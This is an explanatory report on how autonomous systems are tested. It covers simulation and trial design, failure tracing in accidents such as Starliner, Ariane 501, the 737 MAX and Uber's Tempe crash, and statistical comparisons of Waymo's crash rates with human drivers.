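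| Live-virtual | The aircraft in flight, with some simulated surroundings | How it reacts to dangers that are too risky to stage |
| Live developmental test | The aircraft and a course that the testers control | How it copes with real wind, light and vibration |
| Operational test | The whole mission, with typical users | Whether casualties get help in time |

According to the guidebook, fast simulations can cover trillions of scenarios, but only because they simplify. Operational tests are the most accurate, but they are too slow and expensive to cover many circumstances. For example, a team that can stage four full missions a day needs eight days to run 32. According to the guidebook, the earlier stages of testing are likely to reduce the cost by eliminating unnecessary full-system tests and preventing expensive rework, but the guidebook reports no measurement of these savings.

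Simulations can also help testers find the most informative flights. *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems* (Scheidt, 2016) describes a search for faults that would cause a disaster before a person could step in but that the software could still resolve. In one example, 4.17 seconds of testing covered every combination of failures that could cause a disaster within one second. These faults deserve priority because a safety pilot can't intervene in time.

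Live-virtual tests address the danger to testers. In early 2014, at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center, Scheidt and his colleagues flew a small hand-launched aircraft in a system that could surround it with simulated aircraft, threats and targets. A watchdog program checked that the aircraft stayed within safety limits. The medical aircraft could similarly fly over an empty field while avoiding simulated power lines.

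A watchdog that can take control allows testers to try more dangerous manoeuvres, but according to the guidebook, its safety limits are hard to define and to check in real time. If the watchdog takes over, the mission should count as a failure even if nobody is hurt. If the aircraft won't carry the watchdog in service, the tested version is safer than the one that will be used.

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. Porter and colleagues recommend training these systems like junior doctors. Operators first use the least risky function under supervision, while the machine records what it would have done with more freedom. For example, the medical aircraft might fly to casualties while a crew member chooses the drop spot. Testers could then compare the spot the aircraft would have chosen with the crew member's choice before letting it drop a kit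 unaided.

### Approving a simulation as evidence

Simulated missions can count as evidence only after someone decides that the simulator is good enough for a stated use. The US military calls this decision accreditation. It follows verification and validation of the simulator, and the guidebook refers testers to DoD Instruction 5000.61 for the rules. A simulator that predicts flight times well may provide acceptable evidence about the aircraft's range, but not about whether a frightened bystander can open the kit.

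To validate the simulator, testers must run the same missions in the simulator and in the field and compare the results. The guidebook calls for comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose a flight has a 12-minute limit. Simulated flights average 8 minutes with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and real flights average 8.1 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.5. The averages nearly match, but if flight times follow a normal distribution, the simulator predicts that about one flight in 32,000 will be late, while about one real flight in 17 is late.

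The test flights should also be ones the developers didn't use to tune the simulator, since a simulator can match old data closely but predict new flights badly. Where practical, testers following the guidebook run the vehicle's actual software in the simulation and use government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests. Running that software faster than real time can make the results less realistic if it was designed to run only at normal speed.

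Testers have to review the approval when the aircraft or its surroundings change. Under the guidebook, simulation complements live testing but never replaces it.

### Designing the aircraft's trial

For the medical aircraft's own trial, suppose the simulations and the rescue service's records point to five conditions that might matter:

| Factor | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | High | Low |
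| Wind | Light | Moderate, with gusts |
| Ground | Open hillside | Broken woodland |
| Destination | Broad slope | Close to a ridge |
| Caller's location | Coordinates from a phone | Spoken description |

All the settings lie within the aircraft's operating conditions. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and the testers fly each combination once. Every setting occurs in 16 missions, and every pair of settings from different factors occurs in eight. Each mission provides information about all five factors. If the testers instead started from one standard mission and changed one factor at a time, the same 32 missions would form six groups of only five or six missions each.

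Ten factors with two settings each would give 1,024 combinations, too many to fly. Statisticians can select a fraction of them that still includes every pair of settings equally often. This fraction can miss problems that arise only when several specific conditions occur together, so testers rely on simulation to look for those.

This design is good at exposing problems in uncommon conditions. Suppose low sun coincides with woodland on 5% of real missions, and the aircraft fails on half of those. A random sample of 32 real missions would have about a 56% chance of including such a failure. The designed trial has eight missions in those conditions, so its chance of including one is more than 99%.

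Testers can't control the wind, so they have to test on windy days when they occur and randomize the other factors within each day. They should also avoid leaving all the windy flights until the end, because the crew will have had more practice by then, which could hide the effect of the wind.

The number of missions needed depends on what the trial is for. Thirty-two are enough to find common faults and large differences between conditions, but far too few to show that the aircraft succeeds 99% of the time.

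The choice of participants matters as much as the weather. The dispatchers should come from the rescue service, and the launch crew should have only the training that ordinary crews will get. Each mission needs a new bystander, because someone who has already seen the aircraft will not be surprised by it. The developer's engineers should not operate the controls. An actor can play the casualty during the search, but the testers should substitute a manikin before the drop if the kit could hit someone.

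The testers also need to agree on stopping rules before the first flight:

- After any injury, collision or breach of the 10-metre limit, all flights stop until the testers know the cause.
- If four of the first eight missions fail, the trial stops and the aircraft goes back to its developers.
- Otherwise the trial continues to 32 missions, however good the results look.
- The software stays the same throughout, and an independent panel decides whether a cancelled or interrupted mission counts.

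An aircraft that fails one mission in ten would trigger the second rule only about once in 200 trials, while one that fails half its missions would trigger it 64% of the time. The third rule prevents the testers from stopping after a lucky streak. An aircraft that fails one mission in ten has a 12% chance of completing all of a fixed set of 20 missions, but it is certain to pass eventually if the testers can keep flying until they see 20 successes in a row.

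### Tracing the failures

Suppose 26 of the 32 missions succeed, and five of the six failures happen near a ridge. If ridges made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 17% of the time. With five factors to examine, the odds are better than even that at least one would show such a split by chance, so the testers need another kind of evidence to tell whether ridges matter.

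They can get it from logs of what each part of the system received, what it passed on, and when. In one failed mission, the aircraft circled an empty slope until time ran out. To the people watching, it looked as though the detector had missed the casualty. The log shows otherwise:

| Part of the thread | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's phone | Satellite signals | The casualty's location, correct to 5 metres |
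| Dispatcher | The correct location | The same location |
| Dispatch software | The correct location | A point 50 metres further north, across the ridge |
| Navigation | The wrong point | A flight to within 3 metres of that point |
| Detector | Images of an empty slope | No person found, which was correct |

The testers look for the earliest part that received correct information and passed on something wrong. In this case, it is the dispatch software. The logs show the same error in the other four failures near a ridge. In the 11 successful missions near a ridge, the rounding happened to leave the destination on the correct side. In the sixth failure, the bystander struggled with the latch on the kit and ran out of time.

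Testers can't use logs of the handovers to explain a mistake inside the aircraft's software, so the guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records what the system perceived, how it represented its surroundings and how it reached its decision. These records can help testers tell whether the cause was a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. But they are expensive to build in and can produce an overwhelming amount of data, and testers may still be unable to explain what a neural network did. Porter and colleagues want developers to design the recording system into the machine from the start. They also want testers to have rights to the decision-making software, because commercial secrecy has already prevented testers from examining the inner workings of several systems that would otherwise be transparent.

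In some failures, such as the loop of gusts and search turns, every part responds correctly to what it receives, so testers searching for the earliest error find nothing. They can instead replay the mission in a simulator and change one element at a time. If steadying the camera or delaying the search turn stops the loop, they can then try that change in flight.

Once the developers have fixed the dispatch software, the testers need to fly the 16 ridge missions again rather than relabel the five failures as successes. They should also fly a few other missions in case the fix has caused a new problem. If all 16 ridge missions succeed, the failure rate near ridges could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

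The report also has to explain that the overall success rate of 81% comes from an unrepresentative set of missions, half of which took place near a ridge. Before the fix, the aircraft succeeded on 11 of 16 missions near a ridge and 15 of 16 elsewhere. If only one real mission in ten is near a ridge, the expected success rate in service is about 91%. The testers can make similar adjustments for the other factors, but the result is only as good as the records of where and when people need help. It also can't be used to predict performance in winter or in hills unlike the ones in the trial.

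### Wildfires in Alaska

A much larger mission-level trial took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. It was the final of a competition run by XPRIZE, a non-profit that offers prizes for new technology. According to XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation*, a winning system had to detect and suppress a high-risk fire within 10 minutes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, without disturbing any decoy fires. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) adds that each team had to keep watch for eight hours and deal with up to three controlled fires without human intervention.

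The criteria cover outcome, timeliness and harm. Without the decoys, a system could do well by dropping water on anything warm. The long watch tests whether the system stays ready, which a set of smoke photographs can't do.

The three finalists divided the work among their machines in different ways. Dryad used a network of gas sensors to detect smouldering, one drone to confirm the fire and another to suppress it. AURA Foresight used camera towers and commercially available drones. Anduril, an American defence company, combined a sensor tower with several kinds of aircraft. In each system, a failure at any stage could leave the fire burning.

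No team won the grand prize. The journalist Omar Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two fires and had less than two hours left in its watch to detect the third. A system with an independent 90% chance of detecting each fire would miss two in a row 1% of the time. But misses on the same day may share a cause, such as the weather or a badly placed sensor, so these two don't give a reliable detection rate. They are still strong evidence that the system was not ready for those conditions.

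A perfect result would have been harder to interpret, because three successes out of three would show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate was above 37%. The site also limits the conclusions. XPRIZE chose it partly because few people live there, which makes it safer to light fires and fly experimental aircraft. XPRIZE describes such tests as a step before moving to the edges of towns, where chimney smoke, other aircraft and the need to avoid people could make the task harder.

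The judges still awarded $2.5 million to the three teams for partial progress. T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams to Advance Wildfire Detection* reports that Anduril came first for integrating the steps from detection to suppression, Dryad second for showing end-to-end autonomy, and AURA Foresight third for autonomous detection within the 10-minute limit. These are the organizers' descriptions, not measured success rates. The time and result of each stage for each fire would be more useful to developers, because a team that finds the fire in eight minutes needs to fix different things from a team that never finds it.

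## What accident investigations show about missing tests

When a trial mission fails, testers can trace the fault through their logs, change one thing and fly again. Accident investigators can't repeat the flight, but they also trace the fault, and they go further back to examine which tests the developers ran and which they left out. Two questions help in reading their reports: would a mission-level test have included the condition that triggered the failure, and would a cheaper test, of one part or a few parts together, have exposed the fault?

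### Starliner in 2019: a clock 11 hours out

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. It first flew on 20 December 2019, with nobody aboard. An Atlas V rocket released it on a path that would bring it back to Earth unless it fired its engines 31 minutes after launch. The capsule did not fire them on time (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

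Starliner timed its manoeuvres by a mission clock, which it set using the time from the rocket. According to NASA, it read that time too early, before the final countdown in which the rocket sets the correct launch time. The clock was therefore 11 hours off, and the capsule behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission. Radio trouble delayed the controllers' commands. By the time they had put the capsule into a stable orbit, it had too little fuel to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

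While Starliner was still in orbit, engineers read through the code for the rest of the flight and found a second error, in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module before re-entry. The wrong thrusters would have fired, and the module could have struck the capsule. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a member of NASA's safety panel who saw "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure". The engineers corrected the code before the landing. Neither Boeing's tests nor the flight itself had revealed the error.

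Boeing had tested the software extensively in laboratories in Denver and Houston, including together with the rocket's systems. But it had tested the mission in what its programme manager, John Mulholland, called "chunks". Mulholland said this was because a single run from launch to docking would have occupied the computers for more than 25 hours, and the team preferred to run many tests of shorter phases (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*). He denied that anyone had taken shortcuts, but conceded that in hindsight it was easy to see what Boeing should have done.

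Every launch has a countdown, so a complete simulated mission that began early enough would have included the trigger for the clock error. A run that started at lift-off with the clock already correct would have passed. The length of the run mattered much less, because the missed burn was due 31 minutes after launch. An integration test could have exposed the error by running the rocket's and the capsule's software together from before the final countdown until just after the burn. DOT&E's rule that divided tests must overlap addresses this kind of gap.

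A simulated landing and a test of the separation sequence alone would both have run that sequence, but either would have exposed the second error only if the simulated thrusters responded as the real ones did. NASA's list of actions includes making emulators, the software that stands in for missing hardware, close enough to the flight system to reveal such faults. NASA traced the radio trouble to interference, which a laboratory run of the flight software would not have included unless testers had deliberately added it.

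The investigators made 80 recommendations, which Burghardt breaks down as 21 on testing and simulation, ten on software requirements, 35 on processes and operations, seven on software corrections, and seven on hardware and recording knowledge. The testing recommendations included an end-to-end test before every flight, which, according to ClickOrlando (2020), was to use as much of the flight hardware as possible. According to Mulholland, Boeing promised two runs, one from launch to docking and one from docking to landing. Like other divided tests, these runs can miss problems that build up over a whole mission.

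One complete mission would not have shown that the software was free of errors either. Mulholland told Aviation Week that the flight had successfully exercised about 66% of the capsule's scripts. NASA's head of human spaceflight, Douglas Loverro, said he didn't know whether the software had two errors or many hundreds. Boeing set out to recheck about a million lines of code.

### Starliner in 2024: thrusters outside their limits

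SpaceNews reported that Boeing had completed all 80 actions by June 2021. Starliner flew to the station and back without a crew in May 2022, so it had already completed the planned mission once when two astronauts boarded it in June 2024.

As the crew approached the station, the flight software shut off five of the service module's small thrusters because the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside its limits. The capsule could not move forward, and the crew no longer had full control of its motion. They and the controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. Helium, which pushes the propellant to the engines, leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds. NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty, and a thruster in the crew module also failed on the way down. According to the investigators' report, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed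 them*, a failure of the one remaining backup with people aboard would have led to "a loss of crew".

That report, which NASA released in February 2026, blames gaps in hardware qualification, the testing that shows a part can withstand the conditions of its use. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* adds that engineers relied too heavily on designs that others had approved for different applications. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) explains that the thrusters became so hot that some of the oxidizer turned to vapour before it reached the combustion chamber. Heat also made valve seals bulge into the flow, and a design and manufacturing defect had left those seals poorly held in place.

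According to New Space Economy's unsigned summary of the report, the ground tests missed this because testers fired the thrusters in isolation, without the heat from the larger engines beside them, and cooled them artificially between runs to save time. If that account is right, Boeing did run a component test, but under milder conditions than the mission's.

Boeing's attempt to reproduce the fault on the ground also suggests that repeating the commands a part receives on a mission doesn't necessarily reproduce its surroundings. In July 2024, its engineers put a new thruster through more than 1,000 pulses, following one of the most demanding sequences from launch to docking, and then through five simulated returns of 500 pulses each. They then added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the temperatures in flight, according to Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete,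 data reviews underway* (2024).

The case is often easiest to read as an argument for better component tests, and for some of the faults it is one. The helium seals degraded after long exposure to propellant, which a chemist could have found out with a seal and a jar. For the thrusters the argument is more complicated, because the complete missions did give warning:

| Flight | How far the mission got | Service module thrusters that failed |
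|---|---|---|
| December 2019, no crew | Orbit, but not the station | 10 |
| May 2022, no crew | Station and back | 3 |
| June 2024, two astronauts | Station; returned empty | 5 |

The 2019 failures followed the heavy firing that the clock error caused, so engineers had some reason to treat them as a side effect, but that explanation did not apply to the 2022 failures. According to The Space Review, tests had shown before the 2019 flight that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, as saying that earlier investigations had often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a fault as unexplained, and had sometimes got even the direct cause wrong.

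A flight to the station includes the real heat, so it can reveal that thrusters fail, but the service module doesn't survive re-entry for inspection. New Space Economy also reports that the capsule recorded chamber pressure too seldom to capture many of the short pulses. On the ground, engineers can cover a thruster with sensors, run it until it fails and take it apart, but they would still have needed the flights to learn how hot it gets in flight.

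A single successful mission would not have revealed two further faults. NASA's rules required the propulsion system to be able to bring the capsule out of orbit even after two failures, but the investigators found that it couldn't. SpaceQ (2026) reports that this flaw dated from early development and went unnoticed until shortly before the crewed launch. A mission on which nothing breaks never needs the missing backup, so finding the flaw requires studying the design. The second fault was corrosion in the crew module thruster, probably caused by leftover propellant reacting with air. The capsule had already flown in 2019, and Boeing now plans to flush these thrusters after every landing, which suggests that the damage began between missions.

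Boeing has added heat barriers, parts that carry heat away and software that fires the thrusters less often. Emily B reports that the new design ran about 100°F (56°C) cooler in ground tests. Boeing is also redesigning the valves. Starliner is due to fly again in January 2027 with only cargo, and in 2028 with astronauts. NASA will therefore have evidence from both ground tests and a flight before the redesigned spacecraft carries astronauts.

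### Ariane 501: a guidance unit from an older rocket

The first Ariane 5, Europe's new heavy rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the cause to an inertial reference unit, which measures the rocket's motion and sends its orientation to the main computer. The developers had reused the unit's design and most of its software from Ariane 4.

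One routine in Ariane 5's inertial reference software, reused from Ariane 4, aligned the unit before launch. The routine did nothing useful after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it kept running for part of the flight so that the ground crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late halt. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the routine remained in its software. Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value its 16-bit signed integer could hold.

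The unit treated this as a hardware fault, shut down and sent out a diagnostic pattern. Its backup could not take over because it ran the same software and had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier for the same reason. The main computer read the diagnostic pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles fully to one side to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned sideways to the airflow and began to break apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

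The supplier had tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a supplier testing against the specification had no reason to use it. The developers also simulated the complete rocket, but with a software model in place of the real unit. They gave three reasons: the unit already counted as fully qualified, the laboratory's electronics could not generate sufficiently precise test signals, and a model made it easier to simulate breakdowns. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on separate qualification, or on earlier use in Ariane 4, when the simulation was meant to check the whole system.

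Ariane 5's normal trajectory triggered the failure, so any mission-level test that included the real inertial reference unit would have reproduced the trigger. The board concludes that testing the unit alone would also have exposed the fault, if engineers had put it on a turntable and fed it artificial acceleration signals matching the predicted flight. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the recorded trajectory.

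The simple test depended on information about the mission. In assume-guarantee terms, the software's guarantee held only while horizontal speed stayed low, and nobody had carried that assumption over to Ariane 5. A long record of success on Ariane 4 and a full set of qualification results would have given a buyer strong evidence about the component, but under the wrong operating conditions.

### The 737 MAX: one function in many documents

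Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when the angle between the wing and the airflow was steep. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. In both accidents the sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

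The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved MCAS. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The information was spread across documents that different specialists read, and Boeing had not updated those documents as the design changed. One important change allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer roughly four times as far in one activation as the original design did. The panel recommended that authorities assess how every change to an existing aircraft affects the whole aircraft, and give more attention to how pilots interact with its systems.

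The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would if it activated by mistake. The pilots felt the forces on the control column and saw the trim wheel turn, but Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the activation. In the real aircraft, the same bad reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the pilot's control column, as well as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the accidents faced all these warnings along with the stabilizer movement. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the unwanted movement, whatever its cause.

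This is a common-cause failure in which some of the consequences fall on the crew. A mission-level test could have missed the danger because MCAS does not activate by mistake on a complete flight with a healthy sensor, and Boeing's test aircraft and airline customers had flown a great many such flights. Testers would have had to inject the fault. They needed an integration test, which could have lasted a few minutes, that put an ordinary airline crew in a full flight-deck simulator with one false sensor reading and all its effects.

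Better tests of the separate parts would have helped less. MCAS did what its designers intended when it received a high reading. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the first aircraft by about 21 degrees. A check of the sensor could have revealed this error, but sensors can also fail in flight for other reasons.

MCAS might have passed even a test with a faulty sensor if the test recorded only whether the crew landed safely. On the day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, but the crew eventually cut the electrical power to the stabilizer motor and landed at their destination. As a planned trial, that flight would have counted as one success out of one. Timing the pilots' reactions as well would have made such a trial more informative. Boeing already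 had a result of that kind, according to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and described the outcome as catastrophic.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software recorded. In simplified form:

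| Seconds before impact | Label | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
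| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and had roughly 110 metres to react when its radar first detected Herzberg. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 28 metres, so the sensors detected her well before the car had to brake.

The failure lay in how Uber's software used the sensor data. Uber had not designed it to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Each time her label changed, the tracker discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. When the software recognized an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking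 because false alarms were common. The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies in the meantime, but the operator had been watching a programme on a phone. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, to avoid interference between the two systems' radars. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

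A mission-level test did contain the trigger, since the crash happened while Uber was testing the complete car, with its operator, on a public road at night. Earlier drives evidently had not produced this combination, or had produced it without harm. Road testing was a slow way to look for it and exposed other people to the danger.

An ordinary detector score would have missed the fault for the opposite reason. A test that checked only whether the software found an object where Herzberg was would have counted nearly every frame as correct. An integration test of the detector and tracker, on a recording of someone wheeling a bicycle across a road, would have shown the prediction changing erratically. Open-loop replay would have been enough, because the car hardly changed its behaviour until the last fraction of a second. A closed-loop simulation or a test with a dummy on a closed track would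 also have exposed the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognized a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the time of impact. This result is weaker than it looks because the developers knew what they were fixing.

None of these tests would have evaluated the operator. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety assessment and poor supervision among the contributing factors. In the months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Testing whether one person can stay alert through hours of uneventful driving requires observing real operators on real shifts. Uber's in-car cameras recorded its operators, but managers seldom looked at the footage.

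### How far to trust the missing test

A single accident can disprove a general rule, as Ariane 501 disproved the rule that a rocket is safe if its parts have passed qualification and exchange data correctly. Accidents are much weaker evidence of how often a missing test leads to a loss, because investigators mostly study missions that went wrong.

Accident reports alone cannot show whether a missing test would have prevented losses. Suppose 100 programmes each build a new vehicle, and 80 of them skip the mission-level test. Suppose also that the test is useless, so one programme in ten loses its vehicle whether it tests or not. Ten vehicles are lost, eight of them from programmes that skipped the test, and eight accident reports could truthfully record the omission. To learn whether the test prevents losses, investigators would have to compare the loss rate of the 80 programmes that skipped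 it with that of the 20 that ran it, but the 90 programmes that lost nothing are seldom investigated.

Hindsight also makes missing tests look more obvious than they were. Investigators know which condition to test, whereas the developers had to choose among a vast number of conditions before anything had gone wrong. One safeguard is to ask whether a sensible test plan would have included the condition without any knowledge of the fault. It clearly would have included Ariane's trajectory and Starliner's countdown, since no flight happens without them. Other obvious candidates are a false reading from a sensor that can trigger stabilizer movement by itself and a person crossing a road outside a crosswalk. It is much harder to blame anyone for omitting radio interference on one particular flight path.

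How well the investigators checked their explanation matters too. Engineers reproduced the Ariane failure from the recorded trajectory, which is about the strongest evidence an investigation can provide. Nobody can rerun Starliner's 2019 test programme with longer runs to see what the engineers would have noticed. Outsiders also can't check everything in the Starliner reports, because the full list of 80 actions is proprietary, according to Universe Today, and the 2026 report's sections on the thrusters and helium leaks are among the most heavily redacted, according to The Space Review.

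In several of these cases, the developers or their customer already had a warning. NASA knew about the hot thrusters, a Boeing pilot had reacted too slowly in a simulator, and Uber had recordings of its operators. Another test would have helped only if somebody had acted on the result. The investigators of Starliner's crewed flight identified three root causes, and The Space Review points out that none was technical: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture at NASA that accepted more risk to keep two suppliers of crew flights. An organization with such problems can dismiss a failed mission-level test too.

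Reports on near misses reduce the selection problem a little. NASA investigates events it calls high-visibility close calls, in which nobody was hurt but somebody could have been. It designated about 24 of them between 2004 and early 2020, including Starliner's first flight. But an event enters the record only if officials decide it belongs there. NASA did not classify Starliner's 2024 flight as a mishap at the time, and placed it in the agency's most serious category only in February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed.

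## What the operating records of driverless fleets show

The operating record of a driverless taxi fleet, unlike accident reports, includes the trips on which nothing happened, so researchers can use it to calculate how often harm occurs. It is evidence about the whole system, because every trip depends on the car, its software, the company's remote staff and the surrounding traffic. But the company can collect this evidence only after it has put its cars on public roads.

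Most published comparisons count crashes, which measure only part of how well a taxi does its job. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because they could not handle unlit traffic lights. A crash rate would not include a passenger stuck in one of those cars.

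### Waymo's crashes against human drivers' crashes

The latest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

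| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to anyone involved. Waymo takes its crash data from reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, so outsiders can check it, but the mileage figures come from the company itself.

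Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals only on charts, but its published figures are enough to reconstruct them roughly. By those figures, its vehicles had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023, and about three crashes with serious injuries instead of 58. If the human rates are exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and 85% to 99% for those with serious injuries.

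The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for location because crashes are more common in dense districts. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs. A fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a benchmark of 4.2, even if most human driving in the county is suburban. The mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

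Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes upward because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless companies have had to report even slight bumps, but human drivers rarely report these. To account for this difference, the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. They first reduced 1,692 federal records to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation in use, then kept 159 of them. Waymo cars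 without a human driver were involved in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25% to 40% |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% | 11% to 32% |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 9% | 2% to 37% |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 60% | 35% to 103% |
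| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 24% | 3% to 169% |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 119% | 38% to 369% |

Waymo's lower overall rate is well supported, but the last three intervals all include rates above the human rate. Waymo's later data reduce some of this uncertainty. They include seven injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 93, and nine with cyclists, compared with 65.

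The two analyses found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, even though they count crashes differently. This agreement is reassuring, but the analyses aren't fully independent. Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had worked with Waymo staff to write guidelines for such studies.

The choice of benchmark matters more within a single city. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human benchmark at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. They used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its figure towards the busy districts where its cars drive and added unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would still be 47% below the lower benchmark. The evidence that Waymo's rate is below the human rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for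 how far below it is.

Part of the difference in injuries is because nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. But Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as crashes in which someone was injured.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether driverless fleets are safer than human drivers. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says even its larger mileage is not enough for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. Serious-injury crashes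 are also too rare in individual cities to support a comparison. Waymo reports a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none.

### Average drivers and careful ones

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a fleet safe, and Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard far too low. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with all drivers shows their effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

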